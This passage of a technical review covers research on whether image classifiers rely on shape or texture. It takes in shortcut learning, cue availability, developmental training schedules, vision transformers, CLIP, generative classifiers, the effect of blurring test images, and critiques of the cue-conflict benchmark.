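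The researchers built examples with 50 inputs, one of the simple kind and 49 of the five-band kind. Each input alone was enough to predict the class perfectly. The trained networks used only the simple one. Randomising the other 49 had no effect on their answers, while randomising the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance.

A version with images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, classified the pictures entirely by the digit. They could have used the vehicle, since GoogLeNet distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use.

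Fully connected networks relied on the simple input even when it predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and the complex inputs always did. They reached about 95% accuracy, which rose to 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple input.

These experiments show that a network can completely ignore a useful cue when a simpler one is present, but not that texture is the simpler cue. Shah and colleagues mention texture as an example of a simple but unreliable cue, and they present the link between their results and real photographs as a hypothesis. Their definition of simplicity is hard to apply to photographs because it would require counting the straight pieces of the decision boundary needed to separate cats from elephants, once by fur and once by outline.

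In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how well a linear classifier could recover shape, texture and colour from untrained networks with random weights. Each image showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Colour was easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

They then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was always much easier to recover than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as before training. Training sometimes made the less recoverable cue harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, although that cue predicted the label perfectly.

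The order of shape and texture is the opposite of what one would expect if texture were always simpler. The design of the images probably matters. The textures were fine patterns, distinguishable within a 10-pixel square, while the shapes filled an area up to 128 pixels wide. The study also measured what information the layers contained, not which cue determined the answer when shape and texture conflicted.

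In a separate test without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks an easy cue, which needed only a weighted sum of the inputs, and a hard one, which depended on how inputs combined. The networks preferred the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time.

### Predictivity and availability

The word "simple" therefore covers several properties that can make a cue easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial data in which they could vary the two independently.

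Each example belongs to class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and has two hidden values. The core cue $z_c$ is more predictive, and the shortcut cue $z_s$ is more available. Within a class, each value follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that the value has the same sign as the class:

$$\rho = P\big(y = \text{sign}(z)\big) = \Phi(\mu)$$

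Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their settings, the core cue has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, which gives $\mu_c \approx 1.28$ and $\mu_s \approx 1.04$. The network never sees the hidden values directly. It receives 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_c z_c w_c + \alpha_s z_s w_s$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are random directions and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_s$ set how strongly each cue appears in the input. In this setting the shortcut is 64 times as strong, so let $\alpha_c = 1$ and $\alpha_s = 64$.

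An example of class $+1$ might have $z_c = 1.2$ and $z_s = -1$, so the shortcut points to the wrong class. Within each class, the two values have a correlation of 0.6. The best possible rule is then to answer $+1$ whenever $2.5z_c + z_s$ is positive. Here the sum is $3 - 1 = 2$, so the answer is correct. The factor of 64 doesn't affect this rule, because a classifier can divide it out. In the network's input, though, the core cue contributes 1.2 and the shortcut $-64$. A network that relied on the shortcut would answer $-1$.

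The researchers measured this reliance by testing trained networks on 900 combinations of the two values. A network scored $+1$ if it followed only the shortcut and $-1$ if it followed only the core cue. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the best possible rule, and it reached 0.53 in one illustrated example. When the shortcut was strong enough, networks preferred it even though it was less predictive than the core cue.

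Linear networks showed little of this bias. It appeared with a single hidden layer that replaces negative totals with zero, as convolutional networks do, and it grew with depth. A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one such layer gives a similar result. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s\mu_s > \alpha_c\mu_c$$

In the example, the left side is about 66 and the right side is 1.28. Availability can therefore make up for lower predictivity, and when two cues are equally predictive, the network relies more on the more available one.

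Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also found the effect in images. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and it favoured the larger object. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network still favoured it even if its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background, or removing the background's colour made the network rely more on the bird.

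The researchers suggest that texture, like background, is highly available because it covers many pixels. This is plausible for an elephant that fills the frame, but they did not test it on natural textures.

Together, the studies of competing cues support a narrower version of the Occam's razor explanation. Networks tend to rely on whichever useful cue is easiest to extract, and may learn little about the others, but texture is not the easiest cue in every dataset. ImageNet photographs may favour it because fur and hide predict many labels and fill much of the frame, and because random crops make whole outlines less predictive and less available.

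Training settings also affect which cues a network relies on. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits in which colour was an easy but misleading cue. The networks learned colour before the digits. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the reliance on colour. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had earlier found that larger training steps produced higher shape-bias scores, meaning less reliance on texture, and they too suspected that the added randomness was responsible.

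Noise in the images made networks rely more on colour in Li and colleagues' digits but made ImageNet networks rely less on texture. A likely reason is that noise obscures fine texture but leaves a digit's average colour easy to detect. Damaging the training images should therefore help only if it weakens the unwanted cue more than the intended one.

### The order in which networks see images

Newborns have blurred, low-contrast vision and weak colour perception. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether starting training with similarly degraded images would lead networks to use shape. They used decades of measurements of human vision to build a schedule from birth to age 25. In the main version, each pass through the training images stood for two months of life, and the images gradually became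 sharper, higher in contrast and more colourful. All tests used ordinary sharp images.

The main experiments used ResNet-50 and ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape-bias score of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the schedule raised the score to 70% and the accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger one reached 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 90%, close to the human score. The schedule also raised shape-bias scores for eight other network designs, including transformers, and for networks trained on ImageNet.

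Lu and colleagues chose these three versions partly for their shape-bias scores, so the scores are not a fully independent test. A different set of images, in which the elements of a scene together form the outline of an unrelated object, gives better evidence that the networks learned something about global shape. The strongest version, trained on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylized images.

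Most of the effect came from the contrast schedule, which gave a score of 73% on its own, compared with 85% for contrast, blur and colour together. Blur alone gave 41%, and blur with colour gave 44%. The contrast schedule filters out the fainter components of an image. The researchers' analysis indicates that these carry mostly texture, while the stronger components preserve the overall structure of objects. The schedule may therefore work largely by making texture less available early in training.

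Lu and colleagues also found that the order mattered. A network that received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order used shape less than one trained on the chronological schedule. Both networks received the same range of images, so a wider range cannot explain the difference.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable texture was early in training. They laid artificial textures over small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and each photograph got the texture of its own class with probability $p$. The texture carried no information about the label at $p = 0.10$ and predicted it perfectly at $p = 1$.

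They trained ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network on these images, then continued training with textures that strongly predicted the label. The table shows average results on test images whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

| Early training | Correct object, before further training | Texture answers, before further training | Correct object, after one more pass | Texture answers, after one more pass |
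|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.10$ | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| $p = 0.50$ | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| $p = 0.75$ | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| $p = 1$ | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| $p = 1$, degraded images | 0.0% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

The networks relied more on texture when it was more reliable early on. Degrading the images did not reduce this reliance while the texture still predicted the label. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' results if their contrast schedule weakened natural texture enough to make it a poor cue, whereas Park and colleagues' textures were still easy to detect in the degraded images.

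The benefit of unreliable early textures was temporary. One pass through images with predictive textures removed most of it, and after 48 passes every network classified by texture every time. But Lu and colleagues' networks kept their preference for shape as the images became sharp. This may be because natural texture predicts an image's class less reliably than an artificial pattern assigned to each class.

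## 2021 to 2026: vision transformers and large pretrained models

The networks in the 2018 experiments were all convolutional, and most had learned from about 1.3 million photographs. From 2021, researchers repeated the cue-conflict test on vision transformers, a design in which any part of the image can directly influence any other, and on models trained with billions of images. The shape-bias score reached 87% for a transformer with 22 billion weights and 99% for an image generator used as a classifier. But in 2026, researchers raised an existing model's score from 60% to 96% by blurring the test images, so a high score need not mean that a model has learned to prefer shape.

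### Patches and attention

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. In the usual version, which Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) describe in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The network converts the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers and adds another list that encodes the patch's position. It also includes one extra list, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final value determines the label.

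Each layer then updates every entry using all the others, an operation called self-attention. For each entry $i$, the network computes three lists: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that entry $i$ gives to entry $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The update for entry $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$.

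Three patches from the cat with elephant skin show the left ear, the right ear and some hide. If the left ear's exponents are 2 with itself, 2 with the right ear and 0 with the hide, the weights for the three patches are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The left ear's update then draws equally on the two ears and very little on the hide, however far apart the ears are.

A convolutional network can combine information from distant parts of an image, such as an animal's two ears, only after many layers have widened its receptive fields. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) argue in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that such local connections can lose the global context and so encourage the use of texture. A transformer does not have this restriction, so many researchers expected it to make more use of global shape.

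A vision transformer's design lets it use the arrangement of an image's parts but doesn't force it to. Attention can learn to act like a convolution, as Tuli and colleagues acknowledge, and elephant hide predicts "elephant" just as well for a transformer as for a convolutional network. The transformer also gets information about the arrangement of patches only through position embeddings. Without them, shuffling the patches would leave the class token unchanged, and the network would be as insensitive to layout as a BagNet.

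### The first comparisons with convolutional networks

Tuli and colleagues tested four transformers and a ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, and the transformers had higher shape-bias scores. All five models were trained on the same data, the full ImageNet collection and its 1,000-class subset, but they came from two separate projects with different training settings.

The researchers also trained the smallest transformer and the ResNet-50 further on ImageNet photographs altered by rotation, blur, noise, colour changes and other means. Both became more biased towards shape, and the ResNet lost more accuracy on ordinary photographs. The training schedules again differed because the researchers chose settings to suit each architecture.

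Naseer and colleagues compared networks of similar size. DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, had a higher shape-bias score than ResNet-50, which has 23 million, when both had trained on ImageNet. But transformers usually train with heavy data augmentation, and Hermann and colleagues had already shown that some kinds of augmentation raise ResNet-50's score, so augmentation could account for some or all of the difference.

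They also trained DeiT-S and a smaller transformer, DeiT-T, on Stylized-ImageNet. The models' shape-bias scores came close to the human level, but their accuracy on ordinary photographs was poor. To keep more of that accuracy, they added a shape token to the input alongside the class token, and trained it to reproduce the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. The network could then give two answers for the same image, one from each token.

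| Network | Source of the answer | Shape-bias score | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, stylized training | Class token | 87% | 40.5% |
| DeiT-T with a shape token | Class token | 35% | 71.8% |
| DeiT-T with a shape token | Shape token | 44% | 63.4% |
| DeiT-S, stylized training | Class token | 93% | 52.5% |
| DeiT-S with a shape token | Class token | 39% | 75.3% |
| DeiT-S with a shape token | Shape token | 47% | 67.7% |

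Naseer and colleagues conclude that a single transformer can have both a strong shape bias and a strong texture bias, in separate tokens. The two tokens did learn different things, since their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.35 in DeiT-T, compared with 0.96 for the two tokens in an earlier design. But predictions from the shape token still matched texture more often than shape, and its shape bias was only eight or nine points higher than the class token's.

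Naseer and colleagues also blacked out half the patches in ImageNet photographs at random. DeiT-S, a transformer, still classified 70% of the photographs correctly, and ResNet-50 only 0.1%. This is little evidence that the transformer relied on shape. As they point out, a classifier that relied on texture could also cope with missing patches, because the remaining ones would still contain fur or hide. The black squares also coincided with the transformer's patches, whereas a convolutional filter passes over the squares' edges and responds to them.

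*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that transformers with 32-pixel patches named the shape in cue-conflict images more often than those with 16-pixel patches, although the smaller patches gave better accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports the same pattern in DeiT, and also that most transformers gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than convolutional networks from the family Tuli and colleagues used.

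A larger patch may preserve more of an object's shape, or it may discourage the use of fine texture. Both versions let every patch influence every other, so the reach of attention cannot explain the difference between them. The results suggest that the level of detail a network works with affects its score.

### Error consistency

Researchers also began to compare networks with people by a second measure, error consistency, which indicates whether two observers fail on the same images. Tuli and colleagues define it with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement:

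$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance between two independent observers with the same accuracies.

Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a network on 70%. By chance, both would be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.62$. If they agree on 81% of images, then $\kappa = 0.19/0.38 = 0.5$. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In this example, $\kappa$ can be at most 0.74, because the difference in accuracy limits agreement to 90% of images.

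Measured by kappa, the transformers in Tuli and colleagues' study were more like people than the ResNet was. But kappa does not take into account which wrong answer an observer gives. When the researchers compared all 240 ways of confusing one of the 16 categories with another, the ResNet's errors were closer to people's. They suggest that the shape-bias score could not show this because it leaves out most misclassifications.

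In 2021 Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues published model-vs-human, a benchmark with a larger comparison to human data. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Twelve of its 17 image sets have distortions such as added noise or inverted colours. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized photographs and cue-conflict images. People viewed each image for 200 milliseconds, much as in the 2018 experiment.

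The 2021 study found systematic differences between the images that were difficult for networks and those that were difficult for people. According to Wolff and colleagues, very large models trained on huge and varied datasets later scored highest on the benchmark, until image generators overtook them. Even people agree with one another only moderately, with an average error consistency of 0.43.

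### Scale

The largest of these models was ViT-22B, which Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) present in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. It divides images into 14×14-pixel patches and has nearly 22 billion weights, about a thousand times as many as ResNet-50. It was trained for about three epochs on around 4 billion images, labelled semi-automatically with a hierarchy of 30,000 classes.

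The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) three copies on ImageNet, one each with images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 384-pixel copy had a shape-bias score of 87%, compared with 96% for people and 20 to 30% for most earlier networks.

This result shows that a model can reach a high score without training on stylized images, but not which difference was responsible, because ViT-22B differed from earlier networks in size, data, labels and design all at once. For another task, estimating distances in street scenes, Djolonga and colleagues compared ViT-22B with a smaller transformer trained on the same images, and compared that smaller transformer with a third trained on fewer images. They concluded that size and data both helped, but they reported no such comparison for shape bias.

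Resolution was probably not decisive, since all three copies scored higher than any earlier model. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge because the reported scores are all from fine-tuned copies. Fine-tuning raised accuracy less on other unusual images than on ImageNet itself.

Evidence from smaller models suggests that increasing size alone does not reliably strengthen a model's preference for shape. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* reports a stronger preference for shape in larger transformers. By contrast, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found that accuracy in classifying by shape did not correspond to model size among ResNets trained on 300 million images.

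*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) tested 624 convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. Their scores ranged from about 10% to 60%. More accurate models tended to have higher scores, but the correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The correlation was 0.78 in the ResNeXt family of convolutional networks and 0.22 in the original family of vision transformers, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

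EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained by a method called Noisy Student, had the highest score, at just over 60%. It was also the most accurate of the 624 models. Its score is good evidence that convolution does not limit a network to the low scores of 2018.

Oliveira and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's second-to-last layer represents shape and how much represents texture. They compared the layer's responses to pairs of images that shared only shape or only texture. Models with a larger share for shape had a smaller share for texture, with a correlation of -0.91. Part of this trade-off results from the method, which forces the shares for shape, texture and everything else to add up to 100%.

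### Training with language

Another group of large models learned from captions. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has one network that converts images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. For a batch of $N$ images with their captions, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

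together with a matching error in which each caption has to pick out its image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the training penalises close rivals. The error falls when an image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no further training on the classes. In Wolff and colleagues' tests, a large OpenCLIP model trained on about 2 billion captioned images had a shape-bias score of 60%, far above ResNet-50's 22%. The difference may not come from captions alone, because the two models also differ in design and number of training images.

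Vision-language models, which combine images and text, take instructions or class descriptions in words, so a user might be able to change the cue they rely on without retraining them. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) examines this possibility. A prompt that asks for shape also changes the task, so a higher shape score would show that the model can use shape on request, not that it prefers shape by default.

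Language can also influence an image classifier during training. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of doing this with ordinary labelled images and an existing language model whose weights stayed fixed. The first, explicit guidance, uses a written description of each class. Let $S_v$ be a table of how similar the network's outputs are for each pair of images in a batch, and $S_l$ a table of how similar the descriptions of their classes are. Training minimises

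$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are more alike than those of cats and trucks, the network learns to represent cats and dogs more similarly too. The second method, implicit guidance, uses no descriptions. It inserts a block from the language model between the image network and the final classifier, so the image features have to pass through weights that the language model learned from text.

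The researchers made cue-conflict images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A standard network classified them mainly by texture, and both forms of guidance shifted its answers towards shape. Explicit guidance raised accuracy on ordinary TinyImageNet photographs from 58.7% to 65.6%, and implicit guidance raised it to 60.0%.

Other tests in the same study show that guidance can help little when an unintended cue is very easy to use. In one dataset, each of ten classes had its own colour tint. Accuracy was 16.5% without guidance and at most 18.5% with it, compared with 10% for random guessing. In another, most waterbirds appeared against water during training. Accuracy on waterbirds shown against land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance.

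It is also uncertain how much of the benefit depends on language. Unlike a plain label, a similarity table gives the network information about how classes relate. Kihara and colleagues' image-based teachers provided some of the same information without text.

### Image generators as classifiers

The highest shape-bias scores came from models built to produce images. Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, learned to remove noise from pictures with the help of a written description. To classify a picture $x$ with such a model, one adds noise of strength $t$ to make a damaged copy $x_t$, and the model tries to restore the original several times, each time with the description of a different class $c$. The answer is the class whose description gives the smallest average error:

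$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert x - f(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the restored picture, $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level, and the average is over many random noise samples. If the model restores a picture of a cat with elephant skin better when given "a cat" than when given "an elephant", the answer is "cat".

In 2023 Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported a shape-bias score of 99% for Imagen, slightly above the human score. Its error consistency with people, 0.31, was also the highest for any model at the time. They speculated that the cause was the noise used in training or the task of generating images itself. When they trained a ResNet-50 with the same kind of noise, its score rose to 78%, which supports the first explanation.

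The result attracted attention because it bears on a long-running question about human vision, which is whether the brain mainly extracts features from the incoming image or also uses an internal model of the world to predict what it should see, much as a generator produces pictures. If only generators matched human behaviour, that would favour the second view.

### How much blurring explains

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, whereas most of the networks compared with it use 224-pixel images. Shrinking an image removes its finest detail, as blurring does. Both are low-pass filters, which preserve gradual changes in brightness and weaken rapid ones, so they degrade an animal's fine coat texture more than its outline.

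To test this explanation, they left OpenCLIP's weights unchanged and altered only the test images. In one version, they shrank each image to 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another, they applied a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using weights from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. The accuracy figures in the table cover all 17 sets in the model-vs-human benchmark.

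| Observer | Shape-bias score | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, 384-pixel images | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

Shrinking the images closed 31 points of the 39-point gap in shape bias between OpenCLIP and Imagen, and blurring them closed 36. With either change, OpenCLIP surpassed Imagen in error consistency. ResNet-101, an ordinary convolutional network not trained on captions, reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred images, slightly above the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise. Nearly all the other models also improved on both measures, at least with moderate blurring.

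These results show that a model can reach human-like scores without generating images. They are less direct evidence about Imagen, because Wolff and colleagues altered the input to other models and did not test Imagen without shrinking its input images. Imagen's generative training may still contribute something, such as the last few points of its shape-bias score.

Some of the gain in error consistency may also come from lower accuracy. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and two observers can agree more closely when their accuracies match. The researchers describe a real trade-off between accuracy and consistency with people, because a model that recognises images people cannot must be using information that people do not.

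They explain the effect by the limits of human sight. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears only briefly. The contrast sensitivity function describes how faint a pattern people can detect at each level of detail. For images shown for 200 milliseconds, a Gaussian blur of about 2.5 pixels approximates this function well. Wolff and colleagues had found the best blur by trying different strengths on the benchmark, which could partly explain the match. But filtering the images with the function itself, based on measurements published in 1979, gave almost the same error consistency, 0.365.

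This may also help explain why people in the 2018 experiment rarely named the right texture, even when told to classify by texture. They were shown the same images as the networks, but much of the fine texture may have been lost before they could recognise it.

Limited eyesight is unlikely to explain the whole human preference for shape. The children and adults in Landau, Smith and Jones's study extended new names to objects of the same shape even though they had real objects in front of them rather than images shown for a fifth of a second.

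Blurring the images does not change OpenCLIP's weights, so the rise from 60% to 96% cannot reflect a change in what it learned. The model could already recognise the shapes, and it used them more when the competing texture was weaker. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' evidence that networks contain more information about shape than their classifications show. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in what they have learned, if one receives less detailed images.

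### Shape cues inside transformers

A more direct way to look for shape information is to examine a model's internal layers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the layers of 25 transformers for signs that they separate an object (the figure) from its background (the ground). The models' training methods include learning from class labels, learning from captions, and filling in missing patches.

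For each layer of each model, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell from the layer's representation of a single patch whether the patch belonged to the object or the background. They trained the classifiers on ordinary photographs with one main object, then tested them on copies in which random textures or plain colours filled the object and the background. If the models separated object from background by familiar textures, such as fur against grass, the classifiers should have failed on these copies.

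Most of them still worked well, and for several models accuracy did not fall at all. Classifiers trained on transformers with random weights did much worse even on the original photographs, so the models must have learned this information. Simple rules, such as choosing the region nearest the centre, could not explain the results either.

Further tests used invented shapes to separate the possible cues. The models strongly tended to treat a surrounded region as the figure, and most also favoured regions that bulge outwards. People use both cues. Evidence that the models used parallel edges was mixed, and there was no clear sign that they used symmetry, which also influences people.

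Models trained to recognise objects from ImageNet labels generally did worse on the changed surfaces, particularly plain colours. DeiT III, a later version of the transformer that Naseer and colleagues studied, was an exception. Models trained to fill in missing patches tended to do best, and larger models usually did better than smaller ones. The groups differed in their training images as well as their objectives, so these results do not establish that training on ImageNet labels caused the weaker performance.

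The information was clearest in the middle layers, so a transformer may use shape to separate a cat from its background and still rely on the elephant-skin texture for the final label.

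## 2022 to 2026: disputes over how to measure the bias

Blurring the test images, without changing the model, raised OpenCLIP's shape-bias score by 36 points, so the score depends on the images as well as on what a model has learned. Since 2022, several groups have argued that the cue-conflict images favour texture and have proposed other tests. In most of these tests, ImageNet networks look less dependent on texture than they did in 2018. But the tests measure different things, and none contradicts the observation that ResNet-50 usually follows the texture in the original images.

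### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Style transfer repaints the whole image, including the background. In Burgert and colleagues' example of an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, clock patterns cover the sky as well as the plane. A convolutional network combines evidence from every position, so the texture class has an advantage just by covering more of the picture.

An image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs also keeps the chairs' colours and pieces of their outlines, so a network might answer "chair" because of the texture, the colours or the outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had allowed for this by counting many bottles side by side as a texture. But the more shape a texture contains, the harder it is to tell from a texture answer which cue the network used.

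Kim and colleagues checked how well the cue-conflict images separate shape from texture. For each class, they compared networks' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on two kinds of pure shape images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy in naming the shape was related mainly to accuracy on edge drawings, and hardly at all to accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy in naming the texture was also related to accuracy on the pure shape images. The shape answers in the original test may therefore reflect contours more than overall form, and some of the texture answers may reflect shape.

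Style transfer also doesn't let researchers control the relative strength of the cues. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, elephant hide almost completely obscures a keyboard, and in another a bear is hard to make out among clocks. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Other objections concern the scoring. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it recognises each cue ten times as often.

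The test also uses only 16 categories, while the networks choose among 1,000 classes. If a network's three most probable classes for a cat-shaped image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat" because rabbits are not among the 16 categories, and the network gets credit for a shape that was not its first choice. When Kim and colleagues counted only first choices among all 1,000 classes, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. ResNet-50's shape-bias score changed little, though, from just under 20% with all the classes to 22% with the restricted list.

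### Removing the texture from the background

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the objection about backgrounds. They covered the background of each cue-conflict image with white, in six steps from fully transparent to solid. At the last step, the cat still had elephant skin but stood on a plain white background, much as objects do in tests of children's shape bias.

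They also replaced the classification task with comparisons among three images. For example, a trial might compare the cat with elephant skin to one image with the same cat's outline but the texture of clocks, and another with the same elephant skin but the outline of a car. The network's choice is the alternative whose activations in the second-to-last layer are more similar to those for the first image. Every trial counts as a choice of shape or texture, so the method discards no answers, and random choices would score 50%. They used 33,600 trials for each level of background texture.

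With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 2% of trials, an even stronger preference for texture than Geirhos and colleagues had found. With white backgrounds, it chose the shape slightly more often than the texture. The vision transformers, including a CLIP model, chose the shape in 70 to 80% of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels, by a method called DINO, came close to 100%. Tartaglini and colleagues also tested the supervised models with the original classification procedure and found a similar pattern, so the change of task does not explain the result.

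Part of the preference for shape may come from simple pixel matching. ResNet-50 networks with random weights also favoured shape. The alternative with the matching shape had the same outline in the same place as the first image, so many of their pixels matched. The researchers therefore moved the objects to random positions and varied their size. All the models still chose shape more often than texture, though object size affected how often. With the objects in the centre, every model chose shape in at least 90% of trials when the objects were a fifth of their original size. At full size the scores ranged from 60 to 100%, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 had dropped the most. A larger object shows more of its texture, which makes the texture easier to use.

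In a final experiment, they combined 16 simple shapes with 16 photographed textures unrelated to the training classes. The models favoured shape less strongly with these images, and some favoured texture when the objects were large. When the shapes were in different positions, the untrained ResNet-50 networks chose shape close to 50% of the time, so pixel overlap no longer helped them. The trained ResNet-50 and transformers favoured shape more than their untrained versions did, so ImageNet training seems to have increased sensitivity to shape for these images.

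Geirhos and colleagues and Baker and colleagues had also put textured silhouettes on plain backgrounds in 2018 and still found a moderate preference for texture. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to how the groups filled the silhouettes. Filling a cat's silhouette with a cut-out adds objects such as whole bottles and removes the cat's eyes and other inner features, while style transfer preserves many of the contours inside the cat.

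Doshi and colleagues repeated the background comparison on 86 models, using a version of the shape-bias score that corrects for how well each model recognises shapes. White backgrounds consistently raised the scores. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as that from training on stylized images.

The textured background therefore explains a considerable part of the low scores from 2018. However, the white background is not a neutral test, because it contains nothing that competes with the object's outline. Most photographs show objects in front of grass, furniture or other things with their own textures.

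### Whether the icons prompted people to choose shape

The human side of the comparison has also drawn criticism. In the 2018 experiment, participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this may have led people to look for a matching shape, especially when they were unsure what to do. Tartaglini and colleagues raise the possibility that people recognised both the cat and the elephant skin, and that the icons led them to choose the cat. The neutral instructions gave them no other guidance.

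The 2018 experiments with different instructions do not rule this out, because every group used the same icons, but they make it less likely to be the main explanation. The group told to go by texture could click on the elephant icon whenever they recognised elephant skin, yet they rarely chose the right texture. People who had recognised both cues should have done much better.

Kim and colleagues' survey supports the same conclusion. They showed people example images from each class and then asked them to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. People named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. The icons may have raised the human score of 95.9% somewhat, but there is more evidence that the textures were hard to recognise. A direct test would repeat the original experiment with written category names in place of the icons.

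### Recognising the arrangement of parts

Even with better backgrounds, a high score would not show that a network uses global shape, because the score also rises when a network gets worse at recognising texture. Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem by using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 pieces. Both pictures in a pair contain the same local texture, so a network could not do better just by ignoring texture.

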